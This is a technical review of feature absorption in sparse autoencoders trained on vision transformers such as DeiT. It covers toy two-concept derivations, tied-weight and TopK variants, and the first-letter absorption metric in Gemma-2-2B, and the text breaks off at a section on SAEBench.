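# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders trained on DeiT vision transformers

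## What a sparse autoencoder does to a vision transformer, and what absorption is

Feature absorption is a fault of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the small networks that researchers train to rewrite another network's internal activity as a short list of concepts. Suppose one unit of an SAE fires on pictures of dogs, so a researcher has labelled it "dog", and another fires on beagles. When absorption occurs, a photograph of a beagle activates the "beagle" unit but leaves the "dog" unit at zero. The image classifier still represents the beagle as a dog, but the SAE encodes that information in the "beagle" unit instead of the "dog" unit.

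DeiT (data-efficient image transformer) is a family of image classifiers that Hugo Touvron and colleagues published in 2021. Its training labels name dog breeds but never dogs in general, which makes it an unusual and useful model for testing whether an SAE would find a "dog" unit, and whether that unit would fail to activate on some dogs.

### From an image to the residual stream

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into squares and handles them as a sequence, roughly as a language model handles words. At the usual settings, the image is 224 by 224 pixels and each square is 16 pixels wide, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 squares. A linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. The sequence also includes a class token, or CLS token, which belongs to no square, and the classifier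 uses its final value to label the whole image. DeiT follows the same design. *SaiT* (2022), which presents a method for dropping tokens to save computation, uses DeiT as an example and describes the patch tokens and the CLS token passing together through a stack of layers. The smallest DeiT has 12 layers, and each token is a list of 192 numbers.

Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP) works on each token by itself. Neither step overwrites the token. Each computes an update, and the layer adds the update to what was already there. In the notation of *MoRFI* (2026), a method for identifying SAE units, the tokens $h^{\ell-1}$ that enter layer $\ell$ change like this:

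$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1}))$$

$$h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell}))$$

LayerNorm only puts the vectors on a common scale. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "communication channel" because every part of the network reads from it and writes to it. All the information about the image that later layers use must pass through it, so it is a natural place to attach an SAE.

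A patch token mainly represents its own square of the image and the surroundings, though it also carries some information about the whole image. The CLS token represents the image as a whole. Absorption is easier to test on the CLS token because a single "beagle" label also establishes that the image shows a dog. On a patch of grass next to the beagle, neither the beagle unit nor the dog unit should fire, so a test on patch tokens requires knowing what each patch shows.

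### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one token vector $x$ from a finished model, the backbone, and passes it through a hidden layer that is much wider than $x$. The units of that hidden layer are its latents. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, worked with two backbones that come up again and again in this field: CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone, without labels or text. Their SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

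$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or positive. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, with its bias, decides when latent $i$ fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction $d_i$, the vector that it writes when it fires. The reconstruction is then a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents:

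$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Nothing in these equations forces the condition under which a latent fires to match the direction it writes. Absorption lives in that gap.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The L1 penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses, grows with the total activation of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone.

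*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares ReLU and TopK SAEs and points out that a latent in a ReLU SAE fires based on its own score alone, whereas in a TopK SAE that score must also be among the k highest. This difference matters when diagnosing why a latent is silent.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Researchers choose very different values for it. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained a network with nearly the architecture of the smallest DeiT. Their SAEs expand its 192-dimensional activations into 960 latents, of which about 32 are active on an average image. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an SAE on DINOv2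 with 32,000 latents, of which five are active at a time.

The reason to expect an SAE to find concepts comes from superposition, the idea that a network gives each concept a direction in its activation space and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. Any one picture contains few of those concepts. If so, the shortest accurate description of $x$ should be a list of the concepts in the picture, and pushing the SAE towards short descriptions should lead it to that list. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) expresses the same hope, that sparsity helps to produce units that each stand for "a single, distinct concept".

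There is decent evidence for part of this. Kim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT, which, like DeiT, learned from image labels. They mixed visualisations of SAE latents and of the backbone's raw neurons, 640 per layer, and rated how interpretable each one was without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people with no background in the field did the same. Both groups found the latents clearly easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer.

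The visualisations, however, show only the images and patches on which a latent fires most strongly. A rater can see that those images have something in common, but can't tell whether the latent fires on every image that has it. A "dog" latent that doesn't fire on beagles would still get the top rating.

### ImageNet and its tree of categories

Finding such a hole requires images with labels at more than one level of generality. ImageNet-1k, the standard dataset for training image classifiers, comes close to providing these. It has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, each with one of 1,000 labels. More than a hundred of the labels are dog breeds, but there is no general label for "dog".

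The general categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges nouns by the relation "is a kind of". A beagle is a hound, a hound is a hunting dog, a hunting dog is a dog, and so on up through canines and carnivores to animals. ImageNet's 1,000 labels are the leaves of this tree, so a program can find every broader category of a photograph by following the tree upward from the photograph's label. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used the tree in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* to examine whether vision models' representations match its hierarchy.

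Järve and colleagues sort latents automatically. A latent counts as class-specific if its second-strongest class gets less than half the activation of its strongest. It counts as a superclass latent if a group of two to ten classes stands out from the rest and all of them share the same immediate parent in WordNet. At the end of training, 461 of the 1,406 active latents were class-specific, 42 were superclass latents and 903 were "other". The small number of superclass latents doesn't establish a shortage of general latents, because the rule excludes very broad ones. Dogs, for example, fill more than a hundred classes with many different immediate parents, so a latent that fired evenly on all dogs would be counted as "other". The counts therefore leave open whether a general "dog" latent exists in that network.

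### What absorption is

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered and named feature absorption in language models in *A is for Absorption*. They begin with a hierarchy of two concepts, a parent and a child, in which the child implies the parent. For example, "dog" is the parent of "beagle" because whenever "beagle" is present, so is "dog".

Let $v_{\text{dog}}$ be the direction the backbone uses for dogs, and $v_{\text{beagle}}$ what it adds when the dog is a beagle. The backbone's activation for a beagle photograph then contains $v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{beagle}}$, plus terms for the rest of the image, such as the lawn. The table compares the pair of latents a researcher hopes for with the pair that absorption produces.

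| Latent | Hoped for: fires on | Hoped for: writes | Absorption: fires on | Absorption: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | all dogs | $v_{\text{dog}}$ | all dogs except beagles | $v_{\text{dog}}$ |
| "beagle" | beagles | $v_{\text{beagle}}$ | beagles | $v_{\text{dog}} + v_{\text{beagle}}$ |

Both pairs reconstruct the beagle equally well, but the absorbing pair uses one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity pressure favors it.

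Absorption requires three conditions on the same input: the parent concept is present, the latent that tracks the parent on other inputs doesn't fire or fires too weakly, and the child's latent fires with a decoder direction that includes the parent's direction, so the reconstruction still contains the parent.

In full (or hard) absorption, the parent's latent does not fire. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs* also describes partial absorption, in which the parent's latent sometimes fires weakly and sometimes not at all. This appeared when the relative strengths of the two concepts varied. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use the term soft absorption for a graded pattern across many inputs, in which both latents are active and the parent's tends to fire more weakly as the child's fires more strongly.

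In absorption, the specific latent absorbs cases from the general one, which is left with exceptions, although the word might suggest the reverse. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of one latent for India and another for Asia except India. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a latent for female names that does not activate on "Lily" because "Lily" has its own latent.

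The term is not always used this way. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) attributes unclear visual patterns in its image experiments to "feature absorption", meaning that the learned concepts fail to break down into subconcepts. This is close to the reverse of the usual meaning. An example appears in the discussion around an SAE that hugofry trained on CLIP in *Towards multimodal interpretability*, where the images that most strongly activated the dog latents showed a mix of many breeds. Such a latent may fire on a beagle, but the SAE lacks a separate latent for beagles.

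Feature splitting is the phenomenon most easily confused with absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates it with a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. Similarly, a larger SAE might have latents for hounds, terriers and spaniels but none for "dog". A researcher looking for the "dog" latent would notice that it was missing. Absorption is harder to notice because the "dog" latent still exists and activates on most dogs.

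Chanin and colleagues do not regard splitting as necessarily harmful, because the pieces are easy to identify. People can often guess them beforehand, too. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* contrasts splitting with absorption using the example of a latent for words that start with "s". Anyone could predict that it would split into capital and small letters, but hardly anyone would predict that it skips the word "short".

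Absorption and splitting are harder to distinguish than these examples suggest, and Chanin and colleagues introduce absorption as a variant of splitting. If every breed's latent took over $v_{\text{dog}}$, the general latent would no longer fire on any pedigree dog. Practically every dog in ImageNet has a breed label, so the result there would be hard to tell from a split.

A latent with several unrelated meanings has a different defect from absorption. Zhang and colleagues treat a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires, and one of their illustrations is a unit that fires on both tigers and cars. No single label fits that whole set. In absorption, a "dog" latent might not fire on beagles, so its set is missing inputs that its label covers.

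A "dog" latent may also fail to activate for reasons other than absorption, such as the dog being blurred or half hidden. If no other latent writes $v_{\text{dog}}$, the reconstruction loses it. Such misses should depend on image quality, while absorption depends on the concept shown. Even on a clear photograph of a beagle, an inactive "dog" latent does not prove absorption, because in a TopK SAE the latent can have a positive score and still be excluded when $k$ others score higher. Zhang and colleagues call this rank interference. Showing absorption requires establishing that the backbone's activations still contain "dog", usually with a probe (a simple classifier trained on those activations), and that the "beagle" latent writes "dog" into the reconstruction.

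Nobody appears to have published such a test on DeiT. The closest work is by Järve and colleagues, who counted latents but did not look for gaps in them. Grandien and colleagues measured absorption in other vision models, and report that both hard and soft absorption are a persistent problem in SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encodings of Gemma-4 E2B, a small Google model that takes images as well as text.

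## A two-concept model that shows why sparsity produces absorption

The smallest case that produces absorption has two concepts and two latents. Let $g = v_{\text{dog}}$ and $s = v_{\text{beagle}}$ be orthogonal unit vectors. A beagle gives the activation $x = g + s$, and any other dog gives $x = g$. This model leaves out the SAE's biases and everything else in the image.

### The cost of a beagle

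In the faithful code, the "dog" latent reads and writes $g$, and the "beagle" latent reads and writes $s$. On a beagle, both fire with strength 1, so the L1 penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ and two latents are active.

Now tilt the "beagle" latent's decoder direction halfway towards $g$, so that it becomes $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps its length at 1. If this latent fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$, it writes the whole beagle by itself:

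$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}} = g + s$$

The L1 cost is now $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, only one latent is active, and the reconstruction is still exact.

This works only if the "dog" latent stays silent on beagles, because otherwise it would write $g$ a second time. An encoder that reads along $g - s$ does the job:

$$(g-s)\cdot g = 1 \qquad\qquad (g-s)\cdot(g+s) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The "beagle" latent reads along $\sqrt{2}\,s$, which gives $\sqrt{2}$ on beagles and 0 on other dogs. Both kinds of picture come out right.

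The "dog" latent's decoder direction is still exactly $g$, so it would perfectly match a probe for "dog". The error is entirely in the encoder. Suppose that 10% of pictures show dogs and 2% show beagles. The latent then has a recall of 80% on dogs and never fires on anything else. Absorption lowers the average L1 penalty per picture from 0.12 to about 0.108.

This reduction is small, but no term in the loss opposes it. No exact code has a lower sparsity penalty, because when every decoder direction has length 1, the strengths of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild (by the triangle inequality), and $g + s$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. Even if $g$ and $s$ aren't at right angles, the absorbed code has the lower penalty as long as they point in different directions, because their sum is then shorter than 2.

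Comparing 2 with 1.41 would be meaningless if the decoder directions could have any length and the L1 penalty ignored it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Aligned Training* that scaling the encoder down and the decoder up by the same factor can then make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the reconstruction. Researchers therefore either fix the decoder directions at length 1 or multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction.

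### TopK SAEs gain a slot

A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption can still reduce its reconstruction error. With $k = 1$, the faithful code can reconstruct only one of $g$ and $s$ for a beagle image, which leaves a squared error of 1. The absorbed code reconstructs both with a single latent and leaves no error. With a larger $k$, absorption frees one of the active latents to represent something else in the image, such as the lawn or the collar. If $k$ is large enough to cover everything in the image, both codes have the same error and this argument gives no reason for absorption.

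Chanin and colleagues tested a close relative, the BatchTopK SAE, which applies the limit across a whole batch, so $k$ is the average per input. Their artificial data had 12 concepts. The parent was present on 40% of inputs and the child on 60% of those, while each of the other ten appeared independently on 15% of inputs. With $k = 2$, the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. This fits the slot argument well, because a faithful code needs 2.14 active latents on average, slightly over the limit, while an absorbed code needs 1.90. The run therefore doesn't show what happens when $k$ is well above what a faithful code needs.

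TopK selection also makes absorption harder to detect from the weights. With $k = 1$, the "dog" latent's encoder direction can be $g$, with no $-s$ component. On a beagle, the "dog" latent scores 1 and the "beagle" latent scores $\sqrt{2}$, so TopK keeps only the "beagle" latent. The "dog" latent is then inactive on beagles even though its encoder looks like a normal dog detector.

### Training the toy model

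Training might never find the code with the lower sparsity penalty. To check, Chanin and colleagues built 50-dimensional activations from four concepts at right angles to each other, each of strength 1. One concept was present on 25% of inputs and each of the other three on 5%. They used 100 million of these activations to train a ReLU SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty.

When the four concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then allowed one of the 5% concepts (the child) to appear only where the 25% concept (the parent) was present, and changed nothing else. The encoder of the parent's latent acquired a negative component of the child, and the decoder of the child's latent became a mixture of the two concepts. The other two latents showed no such mixing. The child accounts for a fifth of the parent's appearances, as beagles do among the dogs above,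 so the recall of the parent's latent is again 80%. In one such run, the child's latent fired at 1.42 when both concepts were present, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2}$ of the hand calculation.

Partial absorption appeared when the researchers let the parent's strength vary around 1:

| Strength of parent | Strength of child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
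| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent writes parent and child in a fixed ratio, so it can't track changes in the parent's strength. From these figures, it supplies about 0.78 of the parent on every input that contains the child, and the parent's latent fires only when the parent's strength exceeds that, to make up the difference. The total activation on the second row is 1.49, still well under the faithful code's 2. If the same thing happened in an image model, then whenever a breed latent fired, the "dog" latent would stay off if the dog direction was faint and fire only weakly if it was strong.

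Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another run, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. This absorption is mild, but its degree depends on the sparsity penalty. A similar 2024 run with an L1 weight four times as large produced full absorption, with the parent's latent at zero when both were present. The child's latent then fired at 0.70 when the child appeared alone, so the SAE reconstructed about half of the child and half of the absent parent. Because such inputs were rare, these errors added less to the training loss than the sparser activations removed.

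This last case hardly arises for ImageNet's labels, because every beagle is a dog in WordNet. A backbone's activations may not follow the labels as strictly.

### What tied weights prevent, and what they cost

Absorption in a ReLU SAE requires latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ. The obvious countermeasure is to tie the weights so that each latent uses the same direction for both.

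Tying the weights rules out the absorbed solution in the dog example. A tied "dog" latent that reads along $g$ scores 1 on beagles and on other dogs, so it fires on both. One that reads along $g - s$ stays off on beagles, but it also writes $g - s$, so it reconstructs every terrier with a negative beagle component. The faithful pair has neither problem. In toy experiments from 2024, an SAE with tied weights did recover all four concepts despite the hierarchy. It also recovered all ten concepts in a nine-dimensional space, where the directions had to overlap, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

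The protection doesn't hold for every TopK SAE. One counterexample has $k = 1$ and tied latents along $g$ ("dog") and $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ ("beagle"). On a dog of another breed, they score 1 and 0.71, so only the "dog" latent fires. On a beagle, they score 1 and 1.41, so only the "beagle" latent fires. Both reconstructions are exact, but the "dog" latent doesn't fire on any beagle, even with tied weights.

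Brzozowski and Chung tested tying on two real language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents. It reduced the number of dead latents, which never fire, but made reconstruction worse. A likely reason is that when concept directions aren't at right angles, an untied encoder can tilt away from a neighbouring concept to avoid firing on it by mistake, but a tied encoder can't.

Their own proposal is milder. It lets the two directions differ but requires their inner product to equal 1 for every latent, and in their tests it improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead latents. It doesn't rule out absorption, though. The absorbed pair already satisfies the rule:

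$$(g-s)\cdot g = 1 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{2}\,s\cdot\frac{g+s}{\sqrt{2}} = 1$$

Tying also doesn't fix hedging, a related fault that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe in *Feature Hedging*, a study of SAEs with fewer latents than features. Suppose one latent has to represent both "dog" and "beagle". Since beagles are a fifth of all dogs, the single direction that reconstructs them best is tilted about 13 degrees from $g$ towards $s$, so the "dog" latent includes a little beagle. Their trained SAE learned nearly this direction, with a beagle component about a quarter the size of the dog component.

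Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. It affects both the encoder and the decoder, so tying their weights does not prevent it. Hedging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower, whereas absorption gets worse as it gets wider. Shrinking an SAE until it has no "beagle" latent would eliminate the absorption of beagles but leave a "dog" latent that is slightly wrong on every dog.

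### The proof and how far it reaches

Chanin and colleagues also give a short proof that absorption lowers the loss. They describe a range of SAEs by a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption). In the notation of the dog example, the weights are:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
| "beagle" | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

On a beagle, the "dog" latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the "beagle" latent at 1. Their contributions sum to $(1-\delta)g + s + \delta g = g + s$, so the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty on a beagle is $2 - \delta$. Increasing $\delta$ therefore lowers the average penalty over the data in proportion to how often beagles occur, and gradient descent along this path ends at full absorption.

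The proof assumes directions at right angles, concepts of strength exactly 1, a strict hierarchy, no biases, and other latents that already work perfectly. It also lets the "beagle" decoder grow longer as $\delta$ rises, which is why the cost falls all the way to 1 and not to 1.41. With the length held at 1, the cost of a beagle becomes

$$\sqrt{1+\delta^2} + 1 - \delta$$

This decreases over the whole range, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion still holds after the correction.

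The proof can't show that training follows this path, since it compares only SAEs that lie on it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different account of where training ends up in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In one of their examples, the parent "Dog" has four breeds. One latent responds only to border collies, and another responds to golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. They prove that whenever an SAE can have one latent for a whole family, it can also have this split arrangement. They connect such arrangements with partial minima, points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't reduce the error.

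In the two-concept model, absorption is the best solution available, so better training would produce more of it. Tang and colleagues' analysis instead attributes absorption to training getting stuck at a solution with some error left over, which a better optimiser might escape. Their analysis uses reconstruction error without an L1 penalty and approximates concepts as so rare that each appears alone. It therefore leaves out the case the two-concept model depends on, in which a parent and child both contribute to the same activation. The two-concept model seems the better guide for "dog" and "beagle", and the toy runs support it because their activations almost exactly matched its predictions.

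Experiments on larger artificial data sets give more reason to be cautious about generalizing from the two-concept model. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, packed 256 concepts into 64 dimensions, arranged them in pairs, and varied the share of parent-child pairs from none to all. Up to about eight concepts were active at once. If the two-concept optimum carried over, some latents should have merged a parent with its child. None of the 200 trained ReLU SAEs had such a latent, and none recovered all the concepts. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with ordinary small batches, gave the same result.

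These SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their latents didn't match particular concepts. The typical concept's best match had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Between 23% and 48% of the latents were active at a time, 10 to 28 times the true density. Because the codes were hardly sparse, these SAEs are a weak test of what sparsity does once an SAE has found its concepts. They do show that training can fail to reach a lower-loss solution that exists. The type of SAE may matter a good deal. On Tang and colleagues' own benchmark, with 1,000 artificial concepts in 768 dimensions, a ReLU SAE recovered none of the concepts and a TopK SAE recovered 85%.

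### HiPACE and its boundary

The calculations so far cover one parent and one child. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask in *HiPACE* when an SAE should represent a whole family by its shared direction. In their model, every child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the parent's direction, $r_i$ is a direction specific to that child, and $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. Each input contains $k$ children (this $k$ is unrelated to TopK), and each active latent adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$.

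The model has two pure options. One latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and costs $\lambda k$. A single latent for the parent costs only $\lambda$, but it loses what is peculiar to each child, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent's latent is the cheaper option when

$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For a photograph of a beagle and a terrier with $\alpha = 1$, using two breed latents gives a loss of $2\lambda$, and using one "dog" latent gives a loss of $\lambda + 2$. The "dog" latent therefore gives a lower loss when $\lambda > 2$.

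With a single beagle, $k$ is 1 and there is no boundary. The "beagle" latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and the "dog" latent adds $\lambda + 1$, so the specific latent always gives the lower loss. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, and most dog photographs show one breed, so we can learn little from the formula about the standard case unless the backbone's activation mixes several breeds.

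*HiPACE* also uses "absorption" in the opposite direction, to mean that the children collapse into the parent, so "dog" survives and "beagle" disappears. The alternative is one latent per child, with decoder directions of the form $v + \alpha r_i$. When $\alpha = 1$, this is $g + s$, the same direction that the "beagle" latent writes when it has absorbed "dog". The solution that *HiPACE* treats as free of absorption is therefore the one that Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

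The paper's appendix separates three meanings of the word. This report adds the dog examples for comparison.

| Notion | What one checks | Example of absorption | Does the boundary predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Whether the SAE has a latent for the parent in place of the children | "dog" remains, "beagle" has gone | Yes |
| Per-sample firing | Whether a child's latent fires when children are present | "beagle" is silent on a beagle | No |
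| Subset skipping | Whether a latent fires on every member of its concept | "dog" skips beagles | No |

Absorption usually means subset skipping, which is also the sense that matters for a "dog" latent in DeiT. *HiPACE* attributes subset skipping to the dynamics of L1 training, but those dynamics can't fully explain it, because the BatchTopK toy SAE skipped a subset without an L1 penalty.

In 30 artificial settings, the point at which the parent option became better on half of the inputs was always within 15% of the predicted boundary. This check compares the same two options on sampled inputs, so it confirms the algebra more than it tests what SAEs learn. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and they matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The four misses all came from the largest families, with 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what was specific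 to the children.

To study real activations, the researchers used Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet. They preregistered a prediction that the higher a family's estimated boundary, the less often its members would share the same strongest latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41. Family size had distorted the measure, because members of a small family share a strongest latent more often by chance.

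They then developed a second measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent with how well they match the children. They chose its form on 50 families and fixed it before scoring new ones. On the new families the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and families with randomly swapped members didn't reproduce them. These results are real evidence of family structure in the decoder but weaker evidence for the boundary, because the estimate uses family size in place of the number of children active at once, and the measure takes a different form at each layer.

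The paper also rules out hedging as an explanation because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents nearly agree, with a median cosine of 0.94. But a high cosine is no evidence against hedging, which *Feature Hedging* describes as the fault that leaves the two directions in agreement. The cosine would be more informative about subset skipping in a ReLU SAE, where full absorption lowers it to 0.71 for both latents in the dog example. Pythia's SAEs are TopK, which can skip a subset even when the two directions agree perfectly.

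## The first-letter test in language models, where absorption was found and measured

Chanin and colleagues found absorption while checking whether SAE latents in language models reliably detect the concepts they seem to track. They chose the first letter of a word as the concept. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A computer can check whether a token starts with S, so Chanin and colleagues had the correct label for every token in the vocabulary. With a vaguer concept such as deception, a latent might fail to activate because of a fault in the SAE, or it might only appear to fail because the label is wrong.

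### The latent that skips "short"

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The researchers took the residual stream at the token being spelled ("dog" in this example) and trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the other 20% for testing. They then searched each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, for the latent whose encoder direction best matched each probe.

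One or two latents usually stood out for each letter, but no SAE did as well as the probes. The letter latents were rarely wrong when they fired in SAEs with a low L0 but missed many tokens, while those in SAEs with a high L0 missed few tokens but often fired on the wrong ones. Either absorption or a latent that detects its letter poorly would explain the misses at low L0, so the researchers examined individual misses.

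In one SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). It doesn't fire on the token "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "SHORT", fires instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

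To find out whether the model uses this, the researchers ablated the latents one at a time, setting each to zero and letting the model finish its answer. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the SAE didn't disturb the model. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

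That alone doesn't prove absorption, because a model that no longer represents the word "short" could also fail to spell it. The researchers therefore removed the S direction from latent 1085 and ablated the rest, but this had no significant effect. This is strong evidence of absorption, because it shows that the "short" latent carries the parent concept and that the model relies on it there.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the model name a wrong letter by setting the true letter's latent to zero and switching on another letter's latent. With the best SAEs on layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the effect varied widely between tokens. The edit completely changed the answer for some and did nothing for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a letter's latent to zero changes nothing on a token where it is already zero. Other faults in the latents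 could too.

### From one token to an absorption rate

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a procedure:

1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the letter's main latents by k-sparse probing, which means training a classifier that may use only $k$ latents. Start with the best single latent, and add another as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
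3. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The researchers choose the $k$ latents in step 2 by training a probe with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights to zero, and keeping the latents with the largest weights. This step prevents feature splitting from being mistaken for absorption. For example, one SAE on layer 0 has a latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". Going from one latent to two raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. If the procedure kept only the lowercase latent,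 it would count every capitalised L word as a miss.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, the main latents do not activate on 150 of them, and 40 of those 150 pass the ablation test. The absorption rate is 4%, even though the main latents miss 15% of the tokens.

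*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, criticises these rates for relying on three hand-set thresholds and giving no estimate of false positives.

The thresholds seem to be a smaller problem. Chanin and colleagues chose them by inspecting the data, and report that any threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 for F1, and from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in ablation effect, works about equally well.

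False positives are a more serious concern. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that size about one random direction in nine has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with any given probe. The cosine threshold therefore excludes little, and ruling out false positives depends mostly on the ablation test. That test doesn't distinguish a latent that carries the letter from one that carries the word's identity, which the model also needs for spelling. The researchers separated the two for "short" by removing the S direction, but the calculation of the absorption rate doesn't include that check.

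The procedure also misses cases of absorption where the main latent fires weakly or several latents together represent the letter. Chanin and colleagues therefore expect the rate to be an underestimate.

### How the rate changes with width and L0

The researchers tested Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained ReLU SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and those with a lower L0, varied a lot between letters, and had no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues presented these results in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2025.

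*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, by the independent researcher kubadvorak, reports absorption rates for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 12. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445, with a mean of 3.2% across the SAEs tested. The lower rate at the higher L0 fits the two-concept model, since saving an active latent matters most when few can be active.

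Zhang and colleagues compared ReLU and TopK SAEs and also found that absorption across the 26 letters grew with width and sparsity. In their very sparse ReLU SAEs (L0 below about 50), however, the latents closest to a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its tokens, and no other latent absorbed the rest. A researcher who looked only at the missed tokens would have mistaken this failure to learn the letter for severe absorption.

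### How SAEBench changed the measurement

Ablation stops working as a test for absorption in the later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, attention has copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter.

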